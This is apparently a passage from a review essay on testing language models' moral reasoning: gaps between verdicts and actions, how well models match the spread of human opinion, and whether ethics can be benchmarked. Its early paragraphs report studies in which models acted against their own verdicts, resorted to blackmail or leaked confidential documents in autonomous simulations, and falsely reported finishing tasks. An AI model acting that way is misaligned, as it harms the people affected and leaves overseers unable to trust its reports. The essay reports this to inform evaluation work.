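Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, about one time in five OLMo took an action it had judged wrong, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 had a similar gap. Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same underlying Llama model, had no detectable gap. The later stages of training therefore seem to affect whether a model acts on its own verdicts, and a developer can't assume that one version's result applies to another.

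The models could reason before giving a verdict but had to choose an action immediately, which may account for some of the difference. When Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo and Llama think about the stakes first, they acted more in line with their verdicts. But reasoning also made OLMo more likely to follow a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present, which would count as an improvement on a test that measured only rule-breaking.

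A system that chooses the right lettered option on a test may still act differently when given the chance. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that models chose harm more often when they could use a software tool to carry it out than when they only had to state a choice in the same conflict. Van Duijn and colleagues describe simulations in which models that did well on ordinary judgment tests sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. They also discuss a two-week trial in which some agents said they had finished tasks when they hadn't. A developer whose system will send emails should therefore test it with a simulated email account, and check what it sent as well as what it reported.

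### Matching the spread of human verdicts

When people disagree, the most common verdict leaves out much of what they think. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from Reddit, about 32 for each. They asked each of ten models about every dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then measured the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did.

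The best individual models had an average gap of about 0.25. They did well when people nearly all agreed, but the gap rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split, where tossing a coin would have worked better. If 55 percent of people approve, a long series of coin tosses will be off by about 0.05, while a model that always says "acceptable" will be off by 0.45.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's own ten most common. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people often raised on the same topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64 percent. The models they tested are no longer the newest, so these figures are better evidence of what to check than of how current systems perform.

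*Who Gets the Kidney?* found a similar lack of variety. Across 14 choices between patients, 17.3 percent of people's answers differed from the most common one, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for eight models. Models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option, although people chose it in most kinds of case. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

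Further training on people's choices made models flip coins more often, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice instead, and they failed to flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. A developer who checked only the overall number of coin flips could easily miss this.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* argues that a model's answers should be compared with the population's because a single system may answer everyone's questions, even though one person asked 32 times wouldn't give a crowd's range of answers. That is reasonable if the answers are meant to represent the population. But a model could give the same recommendation every time and still correctly estimate that people are evenly split, so the developer should also ask it to estimate the split. An adviser that can accurately say "about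 half of people would disagree" may be more useful than one that gives different advice on different days.

### Agreement with people and the use of norms

All the comparisons with human verdicts measure how closely models agree with people. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that researchers have concentrated on this "moral value problem" and neglected the "moral norm problem" of whether a model can apply moral principles correctly.

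They define the value problem as predicting

P(j | q, π)

where q is a moral question, π is a population and j is a judgment. The task is to predict what share of the population would give each answer. For the norm problem, the model gets a question q and a moral theory T. It must produce a judgment j and a justification r, where r validly derives j from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case.

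For example, q might be whether a nurse may read a patient's diary to find out why he is unhappy. If 70 percent of a town's residents say yes, a model solves the value problem by predicting 70 percent. Suppose T permits reading private papers only with consent or to prevent serious harm. To solve the norm problem, the model has to apply this rule to the patient, who hasn't consented and isn't in danger, and answer that the nurse may not read the diary. A model could solve either problem without solving the other.

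Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often test the first ability and claim to have measured the second. A questionnaire may show that a model treats harm as important, but utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm and reason about it differently. A utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone, while a Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means to help others. The researchers want experts to build shared datasets showing what different theories imply, and evaluators to score a model's reasoning separately from its conclusion.

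This would improve tests of reasoning, but it wouldn't show which theory a system ought to use, because a model could derive correct conclusions from a terrible theory. The name "value problem" is also misleading, because the formula covers only people's judgments. A model's predictions could be right about every verdict in the town without identifying what any resident tries to live by. Some of what people care about is also hard to derive from a theory, such as the mother-in-law's effort in Murdoch's example to see her son's wife fairly.

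### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

A benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. Philosophers designed moral dilemmas to expose tensions between theories and intuitions, so the dilemmas don't come with correct answers. If a developer uses survey answers instead, the score measures agreement with the people surveyed. Scoring a system against the truth would require moral facts that researchers can know, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any.

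They add that the argument holds even if there are moral facts. A system in the real world will eventually meet rare situations that nobody included in the test. Some of its mistakes could be disastrous, whereas a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose the game.

This last point shows that no test can guarantee good behaviour. Crash tests cannot guarantee safety either, but they still find dangerous cars, and a moral test can find failures without measuring ethics as a whole. If a system judges that falsifying waiting times is wrong and then falsifies them, its developer has learned something important without having to settle whether moral facts exist. The argument is much stronger against a company that advertises its product as more ethical because of a higher score. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that prompts people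 to ask whose values they are.

Other researchers have proposed tests that don't need a single correct answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. Three quarters compared verdicts with a reference answer, but only 15 percent assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, and only 4 percent tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information. Just one paper required models to find the moral issue in raw information. The reviewers recommend more tests of that kind, along with tests of reasoning, of whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and of whether users can steer a model towards different ethical outlooks. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, but a panel can rule out some answers without agreeing on the best one.

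Clausen and colleagues also favour testing a model's consistency and certainty, but consistency isn't enough on its own. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes between keeping the same verdict when the options are reordered and keeping it when a user gives a one-sided account. A model that always sided with the person telling the story could pass the first test perfectly.

According to UAB, one co-author's university, Haas and colleagues want evidence of moral competence rather than just plausible advice in the roadmap they published in *Nature* in 2026, because competence is the best sign that a system will be reliable on a large scale. One difficulty they identify, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A good answer may therefore come from a perspective that the model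 won't take next time, which is a reason to repeat a test in different conversations.

### Whether a system should copy people's inconsistency

If people waver, contradict themselves and fail to act on their verdicts, a system that matched them exactly would do the same. Kilov and colleagues compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, so it would not be good at arithmetic. Similarly, hardly anyone would want an assistant that falsified hospital records as often as a frightened employee would. People adopt rules and ask friends for advice partly to avoid repeating their own lapses.

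But a teacher can check answers in arithmetic, whereas a developer who removes an inconsistency in ethics has to decide which of the conflicting answers was the mistake. The participants who redirected a shock once and then refused to do it again looked inconsistent, but some were trying to share the pain fairly. A system that made their choices consistent would no longer reflect that reason. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also argues that hesitation can show that a moral conflict is unresolved. If a system hides that hesitation, its recommendation may seem more authoritative than it should, and patients may find it harder to challenge.

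Whether a system should reproduce people's inconsistencies depends on what the system is for and on the kind of inconsistency. A system that predicts a town's reaction to a new rule for allocating kidneys should reproduce people's contradictions, including any caused by the wording they are likely to hear. An adviser should tell its user when people disagree or when her own answers conflict, but it has no reason to copy her inconsistency. A system that acts shouldn't copy lapses that people themselves regret, or let the order of two patients on a screen affect its choice. It also shouldn't copy a volunteer's wavering on close calls between kidney patients, because those cases would then be decided by a lottery that nobody had chosen, with odds that might depend on how tired the volunteer was.
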